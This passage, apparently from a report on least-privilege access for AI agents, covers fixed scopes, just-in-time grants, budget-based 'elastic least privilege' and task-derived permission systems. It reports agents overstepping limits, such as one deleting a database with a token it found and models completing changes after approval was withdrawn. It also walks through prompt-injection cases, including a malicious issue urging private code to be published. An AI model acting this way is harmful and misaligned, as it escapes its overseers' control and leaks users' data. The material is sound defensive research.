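A fixed scope suits an agent with one job. Microsoft gives the example of a retailer with separate agents for store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory, each with permissions for its own resources. An attacker who tricks the product-comparison agent can't use it to change supplier records. But the three agents share a blueprint, a template from which Entra creates agent identities. Compass Security points out that the blueprint holds the credentials for all of them. Someone who steals those credentials could act as any of the three.

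A general assistant is harder to limit because its scope has to cover every task it might receive. An assistant for all five employees in the role-mining example needs permission to view and edit customers, view and export invoices, and issue refunds. It would have these five of the company's six permissions during every task, however small.

Limiting the assistant to actions that both this scope and the user's rights allow helps a good deal. When Ben uses the assistant, it can only view and edit customers. But this protection now depends mostly on the user's rights, so any excess in them matters again. If another team needs the assistant to delete customers, someone will add that permission to its scope, and the assistant will also be able to delete them when Ana uses it, because she has a forgotten right to do so.

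Wu and colleagues tested a fixed restriction by removing the over-privileged actions from a set of skills and running 249 legitimate tasks. Only 144 (58%) could still finish, because the removed actions were unnecessary for some requests but essential for others. For example, a skill doesn't need to send a report to Telegram when the user asks to see a chart, but it does when she asks to share it.

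They then put each action behind a condition, so that the agent would perform it only if the user's request called for it. All 249 tasks finished, and the number of over-privileged actions across the test tasks fell from 472 to 54. However, the agent's model decides whether each condition holds by reading an instruction in the skill, and some of the remaining 54 actions occurred because the model overlooked that instruction. The conditions reduce unnecessary actions by an agent that hasn't been compromised, but they are the kind of limit that Microsoft warns against relying on, and an attacker may be able to manipulate the model into bypassing them.

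The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends scoping permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. Microsoft also describes its roles as task-based, but each role covers a kind of task, and the agent always holds the basic role. Under Microsoft's procedure and the intersection, the reply agent can still reach the account manager's 40 customers. Scoping permissions to the current task would limit the agent to the customer whose message it is answering, lowering the upper bound from 160 to 4. However, a person or program would have to work out a new scope for every message.

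The two approaches are compatible. The Consensus still calls for each agent to have a unique identity, so that investigators can trace its actions, and for developers to decide which actions to prohibit. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) likewise recommends giving each agent a role that limits what it may ever do, and narrower access within that role for each step. A fixed scope still applies if the program that chooses the task's permissions makes a mistake.

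### How agents accumulate excess

Agents accumulate unneeded permissions much as employees do. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role because its first job is to find problems. Later the team wants it to fix them too, so someone grants a broader role than the fixes require, and nobody narrows it afterward. If a team adds one read and one write permission every quarter, the reply agent's total will rise from 4 to 28 points in two years, about the same as the 27 points for the permissions the account manager herself uses.

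An agent's access can grow without anyone considering the agent. Tool servers request more access for new features and keep it after developers retire those features, according to *MCP-38* (2026). *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all applications that connect agents to tool servers switch on new tools automatically. A list of permitted tools prevents this only if it names each tool, so that a new one stays off until someone approves it.

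Entra offers a similar choice. An administrator can list the permissions that agents inherit from their blueprint, or let them inherit everything, including any permissions the blueprint gets later. Microsoft recommends starting with a list. Compass Security found that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent's own entry, so a reviewer has to check the blueprint as well.

Abandoned agents are easy to miss. When an employee leaves, stopping her pay usually prompts someone to close her account, but nothing similar happens when an agent's project ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another case, where someone shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running. Giving every agent identity an expiry date that its owner must renew would cut off many of these agents. Microsoft also recommends a new approval whenever an agent's work changes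 substantially.

### Telling a real scope from a copied role

An agent with its own identity can still have broad permissions. In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents, those still in development share one project identity. According to Microsoft's *Apply zero-trust identity to agent networks*, publishing an agent gives it a new identity without the old roles, so someone has to assign roles again. That is a good time to assign fewer roles, though copying the old ones is quicker.

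An auditor should start by listing everything the agent can do, including through inherited permissions. Microsoft suggests checking applications for permissions they never use and permissions that a weaker one could replace. The auditor can run both checks on agents too, along with some that look specifically for a role meant for a human.

| Check | Copied human role | Scope made for the agent |
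|---|---|---|
| Compare the agent's permissions with those of employees who do similar work | Nearly the same list | A much shorter list, perhaps with distinctions no employee needs, such as saving drafts but not sending them |
| Look for permissions that only a person would use | Booking holidays, viewing payslips | None |
| Match each permission to the agent's written purpose | Many have no connection to it | Each has a reason |
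| Ask whether a weaker permission would do | Often yes | Rarely |
| Read the history of changes | One bulk grant, followed only by additions | Additions with a recorded reason, and some removals |
| Ask the owner what the agent does | The owner has left or describes a department | The owner can describe the job in a sentence or two |

The auditor should also run the dummy-record test from the tracing procedure, using the agent's credentials directly instead of asking the agent to try. This shows whether the database enforces the limit, since the agent might decline on one occasion even if its credentials allow the action.

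## Granting access just in time

An agent with a fixed scope has the same permissions whether or not it is working. With just-in-time access, it has very few permissions by default and holds others only while a task needs them. This leaves less time for anyone to misuse those extra permissions, but the protection also depends on how much each grant covers and how carefully someone decides whether to approve it.

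### From request to expiry

Suppose a customer asks a company to delete his record, and the support worker passes the job to her agent. The agent has its own identity, which Microsoft recommends keeping from task to task while putting time limits on its permissions. A grant then goes through six steps:

1. The agent starts with a small baseline. It can read tickets and customer records but can't change them.
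2. It requests permission to delete this customer's record and says which ticket the request is for.
3. A rule or a person decides. The rule might approve a deletion if the company has confirmed the customer's identity, and send any other deletion to the support worker.
4. An issuer, which is a program that creates credentials, produces one that covers only this deletion and lasts ten minutes.
5. The database checks the credential and deletes the record.
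6. The credential expires, or someone revokes it early, and the agent returns to its baseline.

Temporary access has to expire automatically. Microsoft warns that without an expiry mechanism it becomes permanent in practice, which is how the support worker kept her right to delete.

Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding whether to allow each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of trusting a broad credential that the agent received at the start. But the agent can still make requests at any time, which is itself a form of standing access. Someone who steals the agent's main credential can request the same deletion, so the check at each call has to stop a thief as well as a confused agent.

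### Shorter access and narrower access

Just-in-time access can still be broad. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) points out that traditional systems for managing administrator access check a person's identity and then open a session for a limited time. That session may grant a whole administrator role. The paper instead proposes tying each of an agent's credentials to one approved action.

For example, the account manager's agent works for two hours a day, and its task needs 4 of the 150 points of authority in her account.

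| Arrangement | Points held while working | Hours a day | Point-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her whole account, all day | 150 | 24 | 3,600 |
| Her whole account, only while working | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| A narrow scope, all day | 4 | 24 | 96 |
| A narrow scope, only while working | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Narrowing the access reduces authority-time by a factor of 37.5, compared with 12 for shortening it. An agent that has the whole account for only six minutes still has all 150 points if it opens a malicious email in that time. A company that can make only one of these changes should usually narrow the access.

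### People approve almost everything

Having a person decide on each request may not be a strong safeguard, because people approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. The article doesn't give the number of users or prompts, the period covered or the method.

The figure doesn't measure how often people approve requests they should have refused, so it doesn't prove that users are careless. If only 1 in 100 requests should have been refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and users who refused 7% would be too strict.

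Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most programmers. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people stop reading requests after seeing many harmless ones, as reviewers do in periodic access reviews.

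People who tire of approval prompts may also recreate standing access. About half of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule always allowing certain terminal commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what would happen. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

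Better approval prompts help somewhat. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the agent earlier copied raw invoice data into that file.

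| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the log alone and the statement of the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas real reviewers see far fewer unsafe requests and so may be less alert.

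Even a careful approval can fail if the agent then does something else. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security flaws of this kind, all now fixed, from three agent products. In 12, the product carried out an action that the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user hadn't seen. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, someone could rewrite a script that the user had already approved running. The credential should therefore specify the exact action and target, and the receiving system should check both.

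### Asking less often

Users can instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded its assigned task. Some participants approved each action, and others relied on an AI model to review the actions. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

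The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did. Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and then mostly said yes when asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Participants rarely made firm rules, so these results don't show that such rules fail. A company's security team could choose "never" for actions an agent has no reason to perform, instead of leaving the choice to each user.

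Grouping requests also means fewer decisions for the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that combine related actions into one request or ask the user to approve a whole plan. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. They may have rejected many plans for being poor solutions rather than for being dangerous. An agent may also depart from an approved plan after reading a malicious message, so its permissions must still cover only what the plan requires.

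A company could instead require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, as Microsoft recommends for deletions, exports and changes of privilege. The account manager used only one of her ten most dangerous permissions in 90 days, so her agent would rarely need to ask for them, and she might actually read the requests. But if the agent can read private data without approval, the company also has to control every way the agent could send that data out.

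Rules in Anthropic's automatic check let the agent read files and edit those in its project without asking, because users can review and undo the edits. A classifier model reviews riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review of important systems.

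### How widely companies use it

Few companies appear to have fully adopted just-in-time access. CyberArk, which sells software for managing privileged access, put the figure at 1% of organisations in its own survey.

In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), long-lived credentials were the most common way of giving access to AI agents and other software accounts, which the report groups together, at 35%. Just-in-time authorisation accounted for 17% and "ephemeral" access for 8%, while about one in ten respondents didn't know. Delinea, which sells identity-security products, paid the research firm Censuswide to survey 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all of whom were using or piloting AI.

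In Delinea's survey, 73% of respondents agreed that standing access for these accounts increases risk, but 74% said they needed it to keep systems running. An agent working overnight can't finish if it has to wait until morning for someone to approve a request. Rules can approve routine requests at any hour, but someone has to write them first.

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, Baron found that 20% of organisations refresh their agents' credentials continuously or for every use, and 33% of respondents were unsure how often their organisation refreshes them. The 20% figure may overstate the use of just-in-time access, because a new credential can grant the same broad permissions as the one it replaces.

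### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a system called elastic least privilege, which would handle most requests without asking a person. Each extra permission has a price for every minute the agent holds it, and the agent pays from a limited budget. The system has three boundaries:

- The **baseline** is the access the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The **envelope** is the most it can obtain without its owner changing the policy.
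- The **ceiling** forbids certain actions and combinations, whatever the agent can afford. It enforces Meta's Rule of Two, so no session can have all three of the dangerous properties.

For permissions above the baseline, the price is:

cost per minute = s × Σ h × w

Here w is the severity weight given earlier (1, 3 or 9), and s is the multiplier for a session that has one (1.5) or two (3) of Meta's properties. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, including refused ones, so requests made in a burst quickly count for more.

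Every extra permission has a time limit. In the paper's example, the agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. Holding a permission uses up the agent's budget, so the agent can release it early to save budget. The budget refills steadily, but if it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every permission above the baseline.

If the agent requests permissions that the envelope and ceiling allow but the budget can't cover, the issuer asks the owner, who can approve a top-up for only those permissions during that task. If the agent keeps needing the same permission, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. It also suggests removing baseline permissions that the agent doesn't use.

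The budget puts a limit on authority-time above the baseline:

authority-time ≤ budget at the start + (refill rate × time elapsed) + top-ups

This follows because s and h are never less than 1, so holding one point of authority for one minute uses at least one unit of the budget. In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. Without top-ups, the agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 point-minutes in a day, or 130 point-hours. With the same weights, an agent that held all the account manager's permissions all day would use 5,760 point-hours.

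The limit applies even if an attacker controls the agent, but only if the agent can get access solely through the issuer. The PocketOS agent would have bypassed the budget because it deleted a database using a token it found on a computer. Someone also has to correctly label the permissions that expose sensitive data or allow outside communication. An attacker could still block legitimate work by using up the budget, and how much of the budget each request uses might reveal which resources are sensitive.

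The idea began in 2004, when JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff a budget of tokens to spend on access. One token represented the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. Researchers later proposed markets where employees could buy such tokens, and roles in which riskier permissions used more of an employee's budget. They worried that these decisions would burden people, and that employees would use up their budgets before the budgets expired.

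Parkinson and colleagues expect agents to compare prices without getting tired. But an agent has no reason of its own to save its budget, so the issuer has to enforce the limit.

### A build repair and an injection

The researchers illustrate the system with a short simulation of a coding agent. They chose settings that make the system's behaviour easy to see, and they didn't test it with a real agent. The simulated user maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The baseline lets the agent read issues on the two public repositories. Strangers can write those issues, so every session starts with untrusted input and s is 1.5.

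In one task, the agent has to fix a failing build, meaning the project's code no longer compiles or passes its tests. Reading the code counts for 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository lets the agent communicate externally, which raises s to 3, so reading and writing together count for (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then requests write access. The rate is now 14 units a minute instead of 12 because this is its second request. It fixes the build in another six minutes and releases both permissions. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14, or 93 units. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

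Most of this saving comes from giving up access early. If the agent had requested both permissions at the start but released them after the same 12 minutes, its total would have been 144 units. Early release accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, and waiting to request write access for the other 51. Real agents may not release access early or wait to request it. In the experiment with privilege labels described earlier, the labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools.

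In the other task, a malicious issue tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent requests read access to one private repository a minute. By the eighth, the agent's total budget use has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the budget can't cover a ninth. The issuer combines that request with the next 21 and asks the owner about all 22 repositories at once. The owner should find this suspicious, because the agent is only supposed to summarise issues. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to the eight repositories it could read.

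The ceiling prevents the leak. The agent twice requests permission to open a pull request on a public repository, and the issuer denies it because the session already combines untrusted input with private data. With only the budget in place, the agent would have had plenty of time to publish the code from eight repositories.

### Access that outlasts the grant

A credential can keep working even after someone notices an attack and ends the grant early. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that many access tokens contain their own permissions and expiry time. The system receiving such a token checks its signature without contacting the issuer, so it doesn't detect that someone has cancelled the access.

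In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured the delay by deleting keys and continuing to send requests with them. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives figures for users' sessions, which apply most directly to agents that sign in as their users. The table also shows how many records the agent in the blast radius example could take during each delay, exporting 50 a minute.

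| Access being withdrawn | Delay | Records exported |
|---|---|---|
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | 4 |
| Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes | 400 to 1,150 |
| Microsoft token, if the receiving system gets revocation notices | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 750 |
| Microsoft token, if it doesn't | Up to 1 hour by default | Up to 3,000 |
| Membership of a Microsoft group | Up to 1 day | All 5,000 |

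Google declined to fix the delay for API keys, then reopened Leon's report as a top-priority bug. The delay for groups matters if a company grants temporary access by adding an agent to a group and later removing it. Revoking the whole session is faster. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access.

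A short expiry time limits the delay because the token stops working without notice from the issuer. But Microsoft found that shorter token lifetimes made its services less reliable and didn't eliminate the risk.

Agents may also go ahead with a change after someone withdraws approval. Santos-Grueiro had five models prepare changes, then withdrew the approval or changed a fact the approval depended on. Without notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With notice, the numbers fell to one and zero, but a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, still completed the change 15 times, often because it had sent the change before the notice could arrive. The dependable solution is for the receiving system to check the approval when it makes the change.

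Just-in-time access doesn't prevent harm during a valid grant, and a compromised agent can send data out within seconds. Irreversible actions therefore still need to be banned or separately approved each time. Parkinson and colleagues add that the approver should see facts from the issuer, such as the task and the permissions requested, because an attacker may have written the agent's explanation.

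Ending a grant also doesn't erase what the agent has read, so the simulated issuer refused the second pull request even after the agent had lost access to the private repositories. The restriction can also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, so the owner needs a way to approve exceptions. A new session removes the risk only if the agent loses its old context (the text the model works from) and any saved memory, and doesn't read the same private data again.

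## Deriving permissions from the task

A just-in-time grant limits how long an agent holds a permission, but the right permissions still have to be chosen. A program can choose them based on the task. When the account manager asks her agent to draft a reply to a customer, the program reads her request, identifies the three permissions the job needs, and grants only those.

### From roles to tasks

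The idea is older than AI agents. In 1997, Thomas and Sandhu proposed task-based authorisation, in which permissions switch on and off as a piece of work moves through its steps. For example, a clerk could issue a refund only while a refund request was pending.

This suits work with fixed steps, but most office work doesn't have them, so companies settled for roles. People get authority for a single task when the task is valuable enough to justify writing it down. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying a house. The buyer signs one contract, and an escrow company makes the payments it requires but can't move any more of the buyer's money after the sale.

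An agent's task already arrives as text, so a program can use it to choose the agent's permissions in about a second or less. As Wu and colleagues found with skills, an action can be necessary for one request and excessive for another, but a role would have to allow it for both.

### Noyan's test

Noyan tested this approach on 600 short tasks that a language model had generated from the written policy of an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, chosen from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. An independent expert's lists matched these almost perfectly. The four most dangerous permissions count for 3 points each, eight others for 2 and the remaining three for 1, so an agent with all 15 has 31 points.

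The system grants a permission only if three layers allow it:

- The **role ceiling** lists the most that any agent in a department may have.
- The **classifier** is a model that reads the task and estimates how likely it is to need each permission.
- The **prohibitions** are rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work requires them.

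The classifier has to be more confident to grant a more dangerous permission. Noyan recommends thresholds of 80%, 60% and 40%, from the most dangerous level to the least. Database access is at the most dangerous level, so the agent doesn't get it if the classifier estimates a 70% chance that the task needs it.

Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with a simple method based on word counts and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given only a prompt with six examples.

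| | Word counts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given a permission they didn't need | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Unneeded permissions, in points per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. The two language models used slightly looser thresholds here, of 70%, 50% and 30%.

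Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked less work than RoBERTa-large but granted more excess permissions. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security control because an attacker can use excess permissions, while missing permissions only interrupt the task. But interruptions can also weaken security if people respond by sharing passwords, as Sinclair and Smith found.

Training RoBERTa-large took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Noyan argues that such a model can supervise a far more capable agent, because it judges the user's request instead of the agent's behaviour. This is plausible for short, specific tasks like those in the test, but less convincing for day-long assignments, because a short description of a long job may reveal little about the permissions it will need.

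### What the 84.4% measures

Noyan's main results compare each arrangement with an agent that holds all 15 permissions. They use the recommended thresholds.

| Limits on the agent | Points removed per task | Share of the 31 points | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
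| All three layers | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

Many companies already give agents a department's role, so the role ceiling is a more realistic baseline than an agent with every permission in the company, which is easy to beat. The ceiling alone leaves 22.35 points, and adding the classifier removes 17.5 of those, or 78.3%.

The measure counts every permission removed, including those removed by mistake, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The extra 0.2 percentage points from adding the ceiling to the classifier come entirely from two tasks in which the ceiling removed a permission that the classifier had correctly granted.

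Noyan's figures can also be used to estimate roughly what a perfect system would score. The classifier leaves the average task with 4.89 points, of which 4.36 are needed and 0.53 are not. A perfect system would remove the unneeded 0.53 and grant the needed permissions that the classifier withheld. These are worth at least 0.21 points per task, because 21 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one. A perfect system would therefore leave at least 4.57 points and remove at most about 85% of the total, so a system that scored 95% would be withholding permissions that the tasks need.

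The under-grants make the system hard to deploy. If the account manager's 20 daily replies were typical of these tasks, four or five would stop for lack of a permission. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for deployment that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and precision to be at least 0.90. Neither language model met both conditions at any of the six settings tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the under-grant rate down to 10%, but with a precision of 0.697. RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks then lacked a needed permission.

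With 100 test tasks, a measured rate of 21% means the true rate could be about 14% to 30%, so the failure probably wasn't due to bad luck. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of approved cases would have cut the rate from 21% to 18% and raised precision to 0.940. The other under-grants were spread fairly evenly across the permissions, so no similar fix would remove most of them.

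### One task through the layers

Suppose an analyst in the invented company's data department asks an agent to fetch today's exchange rates and convert last month's sales figures. The agent needs to read the database and make a web request. Each counts for 3 points.

| Layer | Points left | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | The agent has all 15 permissions |
| Role ceiling | 22 | Removes permissions that the department's agents may never have |
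| Classifier, if it is right | 6 | Leaves database reading and web requests |
| Prohibitions | 6 | Allow the combination, because this department has an exception |

If someone in the security department gave an agent the same task, the prohibitions would remove the web request and the task would fail. The company's policy doesn't give that department an exception.

The layers can also interfere with each other. Suppose the classifier wrongly adds permission to read uploaded files. Another rule forbids every department from combining file access with web requests, so the system removes permission to make web requests, which the analyst needs, and the task fails.

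This didn't happen in Noyan's test, where the prohibitions never took effect when the recommended classifier was on. When Noyan switched the classifier off and applied the prohibitions to the role ceilings alone, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the points in three departments' ceilings, but blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore recommends enforcing the prohibitions while the agent works, so that a rule applies only when the agent tries to use both permissions, but hasn't tested this.

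Even if every layer makes the right decision, the analyst's agent can still read the database and contact any website. An attacker who controls the exchange-rate page could tell the agent to include customer records in its next request. The agent still has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, even though the system has removed 81% of the points.

### Limiting each action

Several other systems reduce this problem by limiting how an agent can use a permission, such as whom it may email or how much it may pay.

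*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each request. If Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy lets it send email only from her account, to addresses at her company, and with "urgent" in the subject, and it forbids deletion. An ordinary program then checks every action against the policy. The model that writes the policy sees Alice's request and information the developer trusts, such as her list of contacts, but not the contents of her emails, so a malicious email can't change the policy.

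*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) also starts with a policy written from the request, but a language model can revise it after each tool call. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether the new policy allows anything the old one didn't. If so, the revision needs approval. Otherwise, the system applies it automatically.

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, has the services do the checking. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi card balance from her Chase account if the card balance is over $1,000.

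1. The user signs the request digitally, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. Each bank uses its own language model to translate the request into the calls it should expect. The researchers call this description a slice.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records where the number came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and passes on the envelope.
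5. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, divides it by four and makes the payment.

If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) adjusts which tools the agent can use at every step. While the agent proposes only to read data, it can use all the read-only tools. When it proposes an action that changes something, it gets only the tool for that action, and a second language model checks whether the call fits the task's progress so far.

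Progent and AgenTRIM report tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions. PAuth reports tests on adapted AgentDojo tasks and some new ones. ASB is a similar set of attacks.

| System | Attacks | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | No success rate; it stopped the agent from obeying one planted email in every task where obeying was inappropriate | The agent completed 12.0 of 20, compared with 14.0 without a policy |
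| Progent | 1.0% succeeded on AgentDojo (39.9% without it) and 3.9% on ASB (70.3% without it) | Completion stayed close to the undefended agent's |
| PAuth | None of 634 forbidden calls went through without the user's approval | 71 of 100 ran without extra approval as first worded, and all 100 after rewriting |
| AgenTRIM | Fewer succeeded than with AgentDojo's four standard defences | The agent completed more than the undefended agent did |

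These results can't be used to rank the systems. Sharma and colleagues wrote the forbidden calls themselves and sent them directly to the services, so their test shows what happens once an agent is compromised. The Progent figures also depend on how often the malicious text fools the agent. Conseca's results come from a small prototype. In that test, the agent completed 12.2 tasks under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, about the same number as under Conseca, but the fixed policy also let it obey the planted email.

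Shi and colleagues measured Progent's low attack rates with every request for more access approved automatically, so the protection came from the policies that the language model wrote, not from the solver. The first policy, without revisions, cut the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who was careful about security.

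AgenTRIM chooses tools by starting from the agent's own proposal, so a compromised agent that proposes to send money gets the tool for sending money. The second model then has to catch the attack, using a summary based partly on tool outputs, which the attacker may have written. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded more often without this model. AgenTRIM also takes about 1.85 times as long as an undefended agent and costs twice as much. Iyer and Babu instead show the agent only the tools that the next step towards its goal requires, and hide risky tools until trusted evidence shows that someone has authorised their use.

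### When the request is vague

People often leave out details that a permission system needs. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack, a messaging service, and add her to "the necessary channels". PAuth can't determine which channels those are, so it prompts the user. This happened in 29 of the 100 tasks as originally worded. The researchers' rewritten version gives the colleague's name and email address and lists two channels.

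Sharma and colleagues reply that vagueness and excess access are separate problems. The request "transfer exactly $100 to Bob" is clear, but an ordinary token would still let the agent transfer any amount to anyone. Clearer requests wouldn't fix broad tokens, but a system that derives permissions from a request can't make them more precise than the request itself.

PAuth proposes that the agent fill in any details missing from the request and show the user the new wording before it starts. The user then makes one decision instead of several, which is an advantage because 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls. But PAuth assumes that the user reads each request carefully before signing it. A compromised agent could fill in an attacker's account number, and the approval studies described earlier suggest that many users would miss it. PAuth also proposes highlighting the details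 that the agent added, which should help.

### When the request is poisoned

An attacker who can change the task description may be able to choose the agent's permissions. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description", but tested it only on legitimate tasks. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may be used to request overly broad permissions. Progent, Conseca and PAuth assume that the user's own request is trustworthy.

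That assumption is reasonable when the account manager types the request herself. It fails for the support worker's agent if the program treats each incoming ticket as the task, because an instruction in a ticket to empty the customer table would then be a reason to grant permission to delete customer records. The program should derive permissions from the employer's instruction, which is to answer the ticket, and treat the ticket as untrusted data. Conseca separates trusted from untrusted information for this purpose.

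The role ceiling is also useful because it doesn't depend on the task text. If no support agent may delete customers, a poisoned ticket can't change that. In Noyan's results, the ceiling adds almost nothing once the classifier is in place, but nobody was trying to fool the classifier in those tasks. Noyan makes a similar point about the prohibitions, arguing that a backup layer should be tested with the earlier layers switched off.

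No system that derives permissions from the task can stop an attack that needs only those permissions. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an AI travel agent to prefer the attacker's hotel. The user asked the agent to book a hotel, so the policy allows the booking. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their tests.

### When a permission is too broad

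In Noyan's test, permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants and 34% of their weight. This permission covers everything from a public price list to customers' bank details, so even a perfect classifier can only allow access to all of it or none.

Noyan proposes splitting the permission by how sensitive the data are, and considers this more useful than improving the classifier. This seems a sensible next step, but the sensitivity labels in the test data were too unreliable to try it. Finer permissions also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it correctly grants each needed permission 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a task that needs two permissions gets both 81% of the time, and one that needs four gets all of them 66% of the time.

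Sharma and colleagues argue that no fixed list of permissions can be fine-grained enough, because a payment can have any amount and any recipient, and the right amount may depend on a balance that nobody has looked up yet. PAuth instead calculates the permitted amount during the task. This requires every service to adopt PAuth or sit behind a trusted intermediary that enforces it, and the services involved receive the text of the user's request.

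Another solution is to give the agent data instead of permission to fetch it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a new agent for each task and shutting it down afterwards. A separate component passes it only the information the task needs. The agent that drafts the account manager's reply would receive one customer's record but no access to the database. A malicious instruction in the customer's message also couldn't stay in the agent's memory and affect the next task.

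### When needs change during the work

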